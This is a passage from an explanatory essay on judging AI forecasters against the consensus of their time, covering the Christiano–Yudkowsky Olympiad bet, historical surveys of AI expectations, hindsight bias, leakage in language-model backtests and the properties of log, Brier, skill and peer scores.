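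In his post, Christiano at first used Bayes' rule to work out how much readers should defer to each man. Readers who had given the two equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold medal, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there was no gold. One commenter thought these factors were far too strong, particularly as neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and suggested 1.05 and 1.005 instead.

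Christiano moved the passage to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a prescription, though he still endorsed the method in general. He explained that readers had other evidence about both men that wasn't independent of the bet. The bet also compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, but readers wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

Both sets of factors are arithmetically correct, but they compare different things. The factor of two compares a 16% chance with an 8% chance. The factor of 1.05 compares two general outlooks on AI, on the assumption that they imply almost the same chance of gold, such as 10.5% and 10%. The smaller factor describes the outlooks more accurately. Christiano had doubled his own figure within a week by reading old problems, without any news about AI. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which he disagreed most, so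 the gap between their numbers probably exaggerated the gap between their views. The forecast itself should still get credit for the full bit.

The outcome also depended partly on luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. If one of the five had been harder, the same systems might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit. When he set the terms, Christiano called the medal a noisy measure because an AI with four attempts might get one unusually easy set of problems.

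### The same 16% against other references

The bet compares Yudkowsky with one person. Around the same time, other people estimated the probability of an AI winning Olympiad gold, including the superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament. The last column shows the score Yudkowsky would have received if no AI had won gold.

| Reference | Date | Chance of gold | Yudkowsky's relative score | If no gold |
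|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | +2.80 bits | −0.22 bits |
| Christiano | Nov 2021, restated Feb 2022 | 8% | +1.00 | −0.13 |
| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | +0.90 | −0.12 |
| Manifold, after an early trade | early 2022 | 40% | −1.32 | +0.49 |
| Manifold, before that trade | early 2022 | 58% | −1.86 | +1.00 |

A reader who started with equal weights would now give Yudkowsky 87% of the weight if the reference were the superforecasters, and 22% if it were the highest Manifold price. Only the comparison with Christiano had rules fixed before the result.

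The superforecasters and experts answered a slightly different question, since the tournament asked them for the year in which an AI would first win gold. They also answered some months after Yudkowsky, so they had more recent information, which makes his lead over them more impressive. But the delay may also have left fewer contests in which an AI could win.

Christiano's 8% also scored 1.80 bits better than the superforecasters' 2.3%, and 0.10 bits worse than the domain experts' 8.6%. This fits his claim that he would beat superforecasters who were new to machine learning and lose to domain experts, although a single question is very little evidence for it. Even though he lost the bet, he could advertise a large win over some of the world's most accurate forecasters.

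Metaculus is a natural reference because Yudkowsky was reacting to its forecast. Against its 8% forecast, he again gains one bit. But Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) counted only open-source systems, a condition Yudkowsky had explicitly set aside. Metaculus users would presumably have given a higher probability to a win by any AI, so one bit overstates his lead over them. The comparison also depends on the date, since the question's median answer was 2039 in November 2021 and had moved to April 2026 by about the start of 2025.

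The Manifold prices are the least reliable figures in the table. Manifold, which was new in early 2022, is a site where users write their own questions and bet play money on the answers. A single trader moved the Olympiad market from 58% to 40% and called the bet "a steal on the merits", so that trader apparently thought the real chance was below 40%. The trader also complained that the bet would tie up the money for years, which discourages people from correcting any long-term market.

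Other Manifold markets had similar problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* described the largest market on the site, which held about as much play money as 20 new users received on joining. The post's author spent some of his own play money to correct a price he thought was wrong, but the price immediately returned to its previous level. In early 2024, the blog Bayesian Investor found that Manifold prices were still too close to 50% because traders spread their attention over too many questions. Such a bias could make a widely shared estimate of 15% or 20% appear as a price of 40%.

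The later price history shows how much the choice of date matters. Around the start of 2024, the main market stood at 31%. A trader on Manifold's *What will be the first year that an AI gets gold* thought this was too high, and noted that the prices there for the two remaining years added up to 24%. Prices for nearly the same event thus differed by seven points between two markets on one site. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal result and the main market's price jumped. The price on Manifold was 82% in early 2025 and 45% later, before the result was known. By one account, it had fallen to about 26% just before OpenAI's announcement because nobody had heard of a serious attempt.

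Yudkowsky's forecast loses 2.36 bits when scored against the 82% price, but that comparison would be unreasonable because the traders had seen three more years of progress. The early 2022 prices have the right date, but they come from a few people trading with play money, so the losses of 1.3 to 1.9 bits against them shouldn't count for much.

Comparing Yudkowsky with specialists in deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, would have been a better test. One commenter on Christiano's post, who sided with Yudkowsky, believed that most people who worked in deep learning without inside knowledge of particular theorem-proving projects would give a probability even higher than 16%. If the typical specialist would have said 25%, Yudkowsky's forecast scored 0.64 bits worse than theirs.

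Christiano replied that opinion in the wider world was probably more divided. He guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but wasn't sure. The commenter's point still made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more contrarian view and his own probability to be closer to 50%. A contrarian call is a forecast that clearly differs from the consensus at the time. If the commenter was right, Christiano was the contrarian among specialists, and Yudkowsky won with a view closer to what they already believed.

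The tournament's domain experts gave a forecast of 8.6%, which suggests the opposite. Because it was recorded, it deserves more weight than one person's impression of what colleagues would say. But domain experts in a tournament on global risks don't necessarily train neural networks, so the two figures may reflect the views of different groups. On the recorded numbers, Yudkowsky was nearly one bit ahead of informed opinion. Whether he was ahead of the people who knew the technique best depends on what they would have said in early 2022.

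## Reconstructing what people believed at the time

An evaluator who wants to know what deep-learning specialists thought of AI's chances at the Olympiad in early 2022 has to work it out from what they wrote, said or bet at the time. Most claims about past opinion need the same treatment. The job takes six steps:

1. Fix the question and the date. Write down what would count as a "yes", the deadline, and the last day from which evidence may come.
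2. Name the group before reading what its members said.
3. Collect only dated evidence, in the original wherever possible.
4. Rank the evidence by how directly it shows the group's probabilities.
5. Turn it into a range of probabilities, and score the forecaster against both ends.
6. Record what is missing, such as people whom nobody asked.

The early 1970s are a good test case because AI researchers of the time have a reputation for wild optimism. Suppose that in 1972 a doubter gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. It didn't arrive, so the doubter was right, but how much credit they deserve depends on how many of their colleagues had the same doubts.

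### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence, best first | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical surveys | Many people's answers to one question | Answers depend on the wording and on who responds |
| Platform and market histories | A number for each date | Many questions attract few participants |
| Bets | Odds that someone backed with money | Only two people, who may have compromised on the odds |
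| Published forecasts | A named person's considered view | People with striking views publish more |
| Papers and grant documents | What researchers assumed or promised | They rarely discuss timing, and applicants have reason to sound hopeful |
| Press quotations | Views of people who published no forecast | Reporters select, shorten and sometimes invent them |
| Later recollection | Views that nobody wrote down | Knowing the outcome changes what people remember |

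For 1972, we have evidence from the top row. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, describes in *Michie Survey* a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. So most respondents shared the doubter's view.

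The 27% is a share of people, not a probability, because the poll apparently didn't ask how confident anyone was. But suppose that each respondent chose the date by which they thought human-level AI was as likely as not. Then the 27% gave it at least an even chance of arriving within 20 years, and everyone else gave it at most an even chance. The group's average probability must lie between these limits:

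Low end: 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.73 × 0 = 13.5%

High end: 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 63.5%

The doubter gave "no" a 90% probability, so the relative score is between log₂(0.9/0.865) = 0.06 bits and log₂(0.9/0.365) = 1.30 bits. The doubter gets some credit at either end of this range, but almost none at the low end.

Even these limits hold only if the answers match what respondents believed. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that respondents seem to have had only five options, so people who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Others may have rounded down to 20. The published account hardly describes the methods, and it isn't clear who ran the poll.

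Relying on famous quotations instead would give a very different view of the period. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, one large collection of public statements contains six from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The median answer in the 1972 poll was 50 years, but a reader who saw only those six statements would think the doubter was alone.

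### How the wording changes the answers

Large surveys are the best evidence available, but small changes in a question can change the answers by decades. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, teams led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

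An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. In 2016, however, the combined forecast gave an even chance of machines doing every task within about 45 years and every occupation within about 120. The two dates were 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap can't be due to optimists answering one and pessimists the other.

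Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave an 80% chance that machines would be able to do everything people do by 2047, and was right. The "tasks" answer gives a reference of 50%, so the forecaster gains log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. The "occupations" answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so the reference for 2047 is between 10% and 50%, and the forecaster could gain up to log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits. Someone who wanted to make the forecaster look far-sighted could therefore choose the occupations figure.

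The form of the question also affects the answers. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave later forecasts when they estimated the probability for a stated year than when they named the year for a stated probability. An evaluator should use the version closest to the question the forecaster answered. If both are equally close, the range has to include the answers to both.

### What people think their colleagues believe

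If no survey exists, the evaluator may ask someone who was in the field what everyone thought. Both sides of the argument about the Olympiad bet did this when they guessed how deep-learning specialists or AI academics would have answered. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) tested how accurate such guesses are.

Their survey ran in May and June 2022 and covered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The published results come from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements, then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five bands of 20 percentage points.

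Respondents' worst predictions were about scaling, which means using more computing power and data. The statement was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the resources that could exist this century. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did.

A researcher who agreed in 2022 would therefore have expected nearly half the field to agree, when about one in six did. A historian who interviewed such people would wrongly conclude that scaling had been a popular view, and would give too little credit to anyone who had backed it. But the statement was very strong, and someone who rejected it could still think scaling was useful. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence.

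More confident respondents were not more accurate. Those who were "completely confident" in their predictions missed by 20.9 points on average, while those who were "slightly confident" missed by 18.5. Respondents did better on some well-known controversies. For example, they predicted that 49% would agree that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% did. An insider's impression that the field was divided seems more useful than an impression that "most people" held a view, because an error of 20 points could easily make a minority view look like the majority view.

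### Quotations and collections of forecasts

A published forecast shows what one person thought on a known date, but a single forecast may be unrepresentative, so it helps to collect many. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

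To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the middle of any range and the median prediction of any group of experts, and he used his own judgment for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline. If someone had predicted only a partial AI, or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

Replacing a range with its midpoint makes predictions easy to plot, but it discards the uncertainty needed for scoring. In 1977 a reporter quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as saying that it would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint rule turns this into a forecast of 2229. A midpoint based on ratios, which suits a range this wide, gives 50 years, or 2027, but McCarthy presumably meant neither date. The rule also turns a poll of dozens of scientists into one data point, with the same weight as a journalist's guess.

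The collection is also a poor sample of the field. Muehlhauser found that three groups made about 70% of its 65 individual forecasts: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky belonged to the 1990s circle and co-founded the organization that assembled the collection, so using it to score him against his contemporaries would partly mean comparing him with other members of that circle.

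People who expect AI soon also have more reason to speak up. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that a writer who expects AI in 2040 will mention it in a book about 2050, while one who expects it in 2080 may leave it out. People who collect predictions can add to this bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of conversation, by 2029. The database of predictions recorded Kurzweil's "yes" and ignored Kapor's "no". AI Impacts estimates that the dates in public statements are earlier than those in surveys by less than a decade.

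The choice of speakers probably matters more. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 41 statements since 2000 in the collection, 13 of them from people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, a small and optimistic part of the field. It suggests that forecasts from surveys and statements together may be decades too early. Relying on surveys alone would not remove this bias, since many of them targeted the same people.

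Errors in handling the data can hide such differences. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet column that Armstrong and Sotala had misread, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil and several others were counted in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from general-intelligence researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers, a difference that specifying the group first would have revealed.

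One entry in the expert column was Brad Darrach, a journalist who wrote in *Life* in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had denied saying this and had written a long rebuttal, but people still cite the quotation as proof of how overconfident the field was. Another researcher complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

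Minsky's own account is not much more reliable. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take from four to 400 years. The earliest trace of this that Muehlhauser could find was from 1981. The best evidence for Minsky's view around 1970 is therefore a prediction he published himself in 1967, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That is still optimistic, though much less so than the magazine's three to eight years.

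An accurate quotation can mislead too. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep the advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. Writers who want an example of failed hype have little reason to quote the rest of the passage. They also have only short-range forecasts to choose from, because a forecast can't have failed until its date has passed.

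### What hindsight does to memory

Later recollection comes last in the ranking because people who know what happened find it hard to imagine not knowing. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) summarizes experiments in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group didn't learn the outcome. Four other groups each read a different ending, only one of which was true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

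In all 24 comparisons, students who had read a particular ending thought it had been more likely than did students who had read no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as if they hadn't, but the difference was still 9.2 points.

The third experiment is closest to what an evaluator does. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Students who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't, so they were attributing their own hindsight to people who couldn't have had it.

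This takes credit away from a forecaster who was right when others were wrong. If the consensus really gave an event 10%, the odds were 1 to 9. Doubling them gives 2 to 9, or 18%. Tom's 90% forecast then earns only log₂(0.9/0.18), or about 2.3 bits, instead of the 3.17 it should have earned.

Forecasters tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students were later unexpectedly asked to recall their estimates, about three-quarters generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

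The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to typical answers imply that students who had given an outcome a 10% chance would remember giving it about 58% if they thought it had happened, and 13% if they thought it hadn't. Some of this is ordinary forgetting, which pulls extreme numbers toward the middle, but forgetting alone wouldn't separate the two cases so widely. If a forecaster who originally said 10% is scored on a remembered 58% against a recorded consensus of 10%, they gain 2.5 bits, although their original forecast would have scored zero.

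The general size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants in the relevant part of the study. One of the failures, a 2025 study of 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference. Evaluators therefore can't correct a remembered probability by subtracting a standard amount, and do better to look for one recorded and dated at the time.

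Scott Alexander had the same difficulty in his 2020 exchange with Mowshowitz. He accepted that his December 2018 estimate of whether Donald Trump would be the Republican nominee might have been silly even when he made it, but wrote that he didn't know "how to surgically remove my hindsight". He also warned against taking comfort in his and Mowshowitz's current agreement, since they might agree only because both knew the result. Mowshowitz suggested that forecasters write down their basic reasoning along with their predictions, which gives later evaluators a better source than memory.

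### When people said nothing

The hardest views to reconstruct are those of people who never stated them. Someone who worked on AI in 2005 and never mentioned its risks, or the prospects of neural networks, may have dismissed them, had no opinion, or had an opinion that nobody asked for. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey between 1972 and 2005 on the timing of human-level AI, and found that the vast majority of early AI papers don't discuss timing. He thought skeptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about it.

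The 1972 poll shows that people can take an idea seriously without writing about it. Respondents also rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". An evaluator who had only the technical papers of the time might have concluded that hardly anyone took the idea seriously.

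A failure to act doesn't prove disbelief either. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at Lake Como in Italy, where ten members of the field discussed the social effects of their work. They predicted risks from machine intelligence but put off acting on them until the technology was more advanced. They claimed it was too early to speculate, which Powell considers disingenuous. Whatever their motives, their later inaction is weak evidence of how likely they thought the danger was.

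The 327 NLP researchers who answered the 2022 survey were about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified, and 17% of those respondents agreed about scaling. The survey alone can't rule out that agreement across the whole group was as low as about 1% (0.05 × 17%), if no one else agreed, or as high as about 96%, if everyone else did.

To get a useful range, the evaluator has to make an assumption about the majority who didn't respond, and should state it. Respondents weren't typical of the field. For example, 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter. If the nonrespondents' rate of agreement was within 15 percentage points of the respondents', then agreement in the whole group was between about 3% and 31%, still well below the 47% that respondents had predicted.

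For many questions from 2005, fewer than 5% of the field answered. An evaluator can still score a forecaster against those who did, as long as the result is labeled as a comparison with them and not with the whole field. Treating everyone else as having assigned a 0% probability would create an extremely pessimistic consensus, and almost any forecaster who turned out to be right would look excellent by comparison.

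### Turning words into a range

Most surviving opinions are phrases such as "at least a decade away". To score one, the evaluator has to decide what probability it implies that the event would happen by the question's deadline, which might be only five years away.

On a weak reading, the expert thought the event had an even chance of happening within ten years. On a strong reading, the expert was 95% sure that it wouldn't. If the chance is the same every year, the five-year probabilities are:

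Weak reading: 1 − √0.5 = 29%

Strong reading: 1 − √0.95 = 2.5%

The square roots appear because five years is half of ten, so the chance of getting through ten years without the event is the chance of getting through five, squared. An expert who thought several breakthroughs had to come first would put less of the probability in the early years, so 29% is probably too high.

The next step is to calculate the score at both ends of the range. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 40% gains between log₂(0.4/0.29) = 0.5 bits and log₂(0.4/0.025) = 4.0 bits. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses between 0.2 and 0.7 bits. So if the event happens, the forecaster beats the expert at both ends of the range, though the size of the gain is very uncertain.

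If the forecaster gave 20% and the event happens, the forecaster is 3.0 bits ahead of the expert on the strong reading of the phrase and about 0.5 bits behind on the weak one. This evidence isn't enough to tell who did better, and using a midpoint would hide that. Looking for another statement by the same expert is more useful than arguing about what the phrase means.

Some forecasters made their beliefs easier to reconstruct by giving ranges and rough probabilities. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone managed it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. His range was therefore about 13 to 30 years. The forecast doesn't include how confident he was in that range, so an evaluator would have to try more than one confidence level, such as 50% and 90%.

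### Language models with a cut-off date

A language model trained only on text from before a certain date offers a new way to study what people believed at the time. For example, an evaluator could train a model on text up to the end of 2004 and ask it about the prospects of neural networks. A person who remembers 2004 has since learned what came next, but the model's training text would contain nothing about it.

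Reconstructing what people believed at the time differs from asking a current model to judge old forecasts. In *How prescient was the early AI safety community?*, Muehlhauser (2026) had versions of Anthropic's Claude assess four documents from before 2015 in light of events up to summer 2026. In his summary, Claude judged both Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI risk and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. Muehlhauser hadn't vetted the results. Because the assessments compare the documents with later events, which the models already knew about, they can't establish how unusual the ideas were in 2006 or 2013.

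Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined backtests, in which a model forecasts past events and is meant to use only earlier information. They found that information about the outcomes can leak in through the model, its search engine and the questions.

A model's training text may include material from after its official cutoff date. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about any meeting that year between President Biden and China's President Xi. When the testers told it that its knowledge ran to November, its response described their meeting of 15 November. Paleka and colleagues allow that this might have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months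 after the official cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

Even if every page has the right date, a search engine's ranking may reflect what later turned out to matter. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. This affects human evaluators too. Someone who searches for AI papers from 2012 will probably first see the ones that later became famous, and may think they were just as prominent at the time.

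The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2025 an evaluator uses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the evaluator already has the answer can deduce that it is "no". In one test set, at least 3.8% of the questions had been settled early in a similar way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for this reason. Questions written afterward from news reports are worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

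If a model has learned the outcome, it will tend to give a higher probability to what happened than informed people did at the time. Like hindsight, this makes the consensus look more accurate than it was and gives too little credit to people who were right to disagree with it.

Even a model with no leaks in its training data learns from what people published, so it inherits the bias toward striking forecasts and misses the views of people who didn't publish. Evaluators could measure this bias by testing the model on questions with known answers. For example, they could ask a model trained on text up to April 2022 to estimate what percentage of NLP researchers agreed with the statement about scaling. An answer near 47% would suggest that the model had learned the field's reputation, while one near 17% would suggest that it had learned what researchers thought.

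## Calculating the score over a whole record

Most people who claim to have beaten the consensus on AI have made more than one forecast, so an evaluator has to combine several comparisons into one result. The evaluator can do this in several ways, and on a short record the choice of method can change who scores better.

### One record, three scores

Suppose the evaluator knows the consensus on five questions that Tom answered. The Brier gain in the last column is the consensus's Brier score minus Tom's, so a positive number favors Tom, as with the relative log score.

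| Question | Tom | Consensus | Happened? | Relative log score | Tom's Brier score | Consensus's Brier score | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | Yes | +0.58 | 0.01 | 0.16 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | Yes | +0.81 | 0.09 | 0.36 | +0.27 |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | No | +0.42 | 0.04 | 0.16 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | No | −0.49 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | Yes | −2.32 | 0.96 | 0.81 | −0.15 |
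| Total | | | | −1.00 | 1.35 | 1.58 | +0.23 |

Three summaries of this record are:

Sum of relative log scores: −1.00 bit

Mean Brier difference: 0.23 / 5 = 0.046 in Tom's favor

Brier skill score: 1 − 1.35/1.58 = 0.15

Tom did better than the consensus on both Brier measures, but his log scores give odds of 2 to 1 that the consensus had the better probabilities. The measures disagree because of the fifth question, where Tom gave the event only a fifth of the probability that the consensus did. That put him 2.32 bits behind the consensus on the log score, more than he gained on the first three questions together. Their Brier scores on that question differ little because both were nearly as bad as possible.

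An evaluator who wants deference weights should use the log score, because Bayes' rule uses it. The Brier difference is safer when the probabilities are rough reconstructions, since mistaking 2% for 10% can't dominate the total. The evaluator should choose between the two before seeing which gives Tom the better result.

### Problems with the skill score

Subtracting the consensus's score preserves Tom's incentive to be honest, but dividing by it doesn't, because that score depends on the outcome.

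Suppose the consensus gives an event 10% and Tom believes the chance is 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the consensus has a Brier score of 0.01, and dividing by that multiplies Tom's score by 100. If it does happen, the consensus scores 0.81, and the division hardly changes Tom's score. He therefore has far more to lose from a "no". His expected skill score is:

Stating 50%: 1 − (0.5 × 0.25/0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25/0.01) = −11.7

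Stating 1.2%: 1 − (0.5 × 0.976/0.81 + 0.5 × 0.00015/0.01) = 0.39

Tom does best by stating 1.2%, even though he thinks the consensus is already much too low.

Jolliffe and Stephenson say in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a skill score stays proper if the reference's score is a constant. Weather forecasters can meet this condition by using the long-run score of a base rate taken from earlier data. Nobody knows the long-run score of the consensus on AI, so this method can't be used here.

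The example is extreme because it uses a single question. Murphy showed in 1973 that skill scores for individual forecasts can reward considerable hedging, which means stating something other than one's belief. A single skill score for a whole collection of forecasts, like Tom's 0.15, generally rewards only a little hedging, and with 100 or more forecasts the problem almost disappears.

*Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores evaluate forecasts consistently, whether or not the scores influence anyone's behavior. This argument applies even to forecasters from 2005, who weren't trying to game a score that nobody had yet calculated. If the chance really was 50%, an improper score can rank a forecast of 1.2% above one of 50%.

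Skill scores are also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considered two equally good forecasters who predict quantities such as temperatures. Their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. If one of them serves as the reference, the other's expected skill score after N forecasts, using squared errors, is:

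Expected skill score = 1 − N/(N − 2)

When two forecasters are equally good, the average skill score should be zero, but it is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for 100. The bias arises because the score divides one forecaster's average error by the other's. Suppose each average error is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The ratio is then 1, 1, 3 or 1/3, which averages 1.33, so the average skill score, which is one minus the ratio, is −0.33. The average difference between the errors is zero.

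The formula doesn't apply directly to probabilities, so Wheatcroft simulated two equally useful sets of probability forecasts. The skill score was biased for both the Brier and log scores, but the plain difference was not. In these examples the bias favors the reference, so a skill score calculated over a short record can make a forecaster look worse than the consensus when the two are equally good.

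### Metaculus's peer score

Metaculus compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula:

Peer score = 100 × [ln(p) − average of ln(pᵢ)] = 100 × ln(p / GM)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the pᵢ are the probabilities the other forecasters gave to it. GM is the geometric mean of the pᵢ, which is the Nth root of the product of all N of them. One bit equals about 69 points. The peer scores on any question add up to zero.

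A forecaster can have a positive peer score and still do worse than the consensus. Suppose an event happens after three other people gave it 2%, 20% and 40%. Their geometric mean is 11.7%, so a forecaster who said 15% gets 25 points. But their median is 20%, and the same forecaster scores 0.42 bits worse than the median. Metaculus's own combined forecast, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, usually has a positive peer score. Metaculus used to calculate a "relative score", log₂(p) − log₂(median of the others), which is closer to what an evaluator of contrarian claims needs.

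The site averages scores over the whole period when a question was scheduled to be open. Forecasters get zero for any time before their first forecast, which rewards forecasting early. If the event happens before the scheduled closing date, everyone also gets zero for the remaining time.

That last rule matters for questions such as whether AI will reach some milestone by 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing a job this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterward. On a similar score that uses 50% as the reference, if the average stopped when the question resolved, the honest forecast would earn an expected 36 points, while saying 99% this week would earn 68. Including zeros for the time after resolution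 changes the expected scores to 56 for the honest forecast and 48 for the exaggerated one.

### Betting against the market

Mowshowitz's 2020 discussion of evaluating predictions includes a method for questions with market prices. The evaluator sets a betting rule in advance, applies it to the forecaster's probabilities, and checks whether the bets would have made money. Mowshowitz preferred small stakes of similar size. He also advised checking by hand any bet that looks unusually good, because a mistake in the recorded price can produce a large imaginary profit. A forecaster's biggest wins against a reconstructed consensus warrant the same suspicion.

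As he pointed out, this method rewards people for disagreeing in the right direction, even if their probabilities are poor. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance and the market price is 50 cents for a share that pays $1 if it happens. One forecaster says 45% and sells, for an expected loss of 10 cents a share. Another says 90% and buys, for an expected profit of 10 cents a share. But the second forecaster has a worse expected Brier score (0.33) than the first forecaster (0.26) or the market (0.25).

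Mowshowitz's "Green Knight" test is harder. It is named after the Arthurian knight who lets an opponent strike first and then returns the blow. The forecaster makes one trade at the market's price, then another of the same size and in the same direction at their own price. Someone who says 90% when the market price is 50 cents therefore buys once at 50 cents and once at 90 cents, for an average price of 70 cents. If the true chance is 60%, they lose money on average. Mowshowitz expected nearly everyone to fail, but said he had once passed convincingly.

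The test is closely related to the Brier score. Let p be the forecaster's probability, m the market's, and y the outcome (1 or 0). If the forecaster buys s shares at each price, the profits are:

At the market's price: s(y − m)

At the forecaster's price: s(y − p)

Together: s(2y − p − m)

Now make the stake equal to the disagreement, so that s = p − m. A negative number means selling. The profit becomes:

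(p − m)(2y − p − m) = (m² − 2my) − (p² − 2py) = (m − y)² − (p − y)²

The last expression is the Brier gain. On Tom's first question, with the consensus instead of the market, the profit is 0.3 × (2 − 0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15, as in the table. So a positive mean Brier difference means the forecaster passed the Green Knight test with stakes that grew with the disagreement.

Setting the stake equal to the gap between the forecaster's stated probability and the market's gives the forecaster a reason to state what it believes. Suppose the market price is 50% and the forecaster believes 80%. With a fixed stake, the forecaster buys one share at the market's price and one at its own stated price. Stating 80% then brings an expected profit of $0.30, but stating 51% brings $0.59 because the second share costs less. When the stake equals the gap, stating 80% brings $0.09 and stating 51% brings less than a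 cent.

### The 2021 predictions

In a real example from April 2021, Alexander published 108 predictions for the rest of the year, and Mowshowitz went through many of them, saying whether he would buy, sell or hold at Alexander's probabilities. Simon M, a user of the forum LessWrong, collected market prices and later scored Alexander, Mowshowitz and the markets on 19 questions. Alexander reported the result in *Grading My 2021 Predictions*.

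| | Mean Brier score | Mean log score | Total relative log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 0.20 | −0.85 | −4.3 bits |
| Mowshowitz | 0.16 | −0.71 | −1.5 bits |
| Market | 0.14 | −0.63 | 0 |

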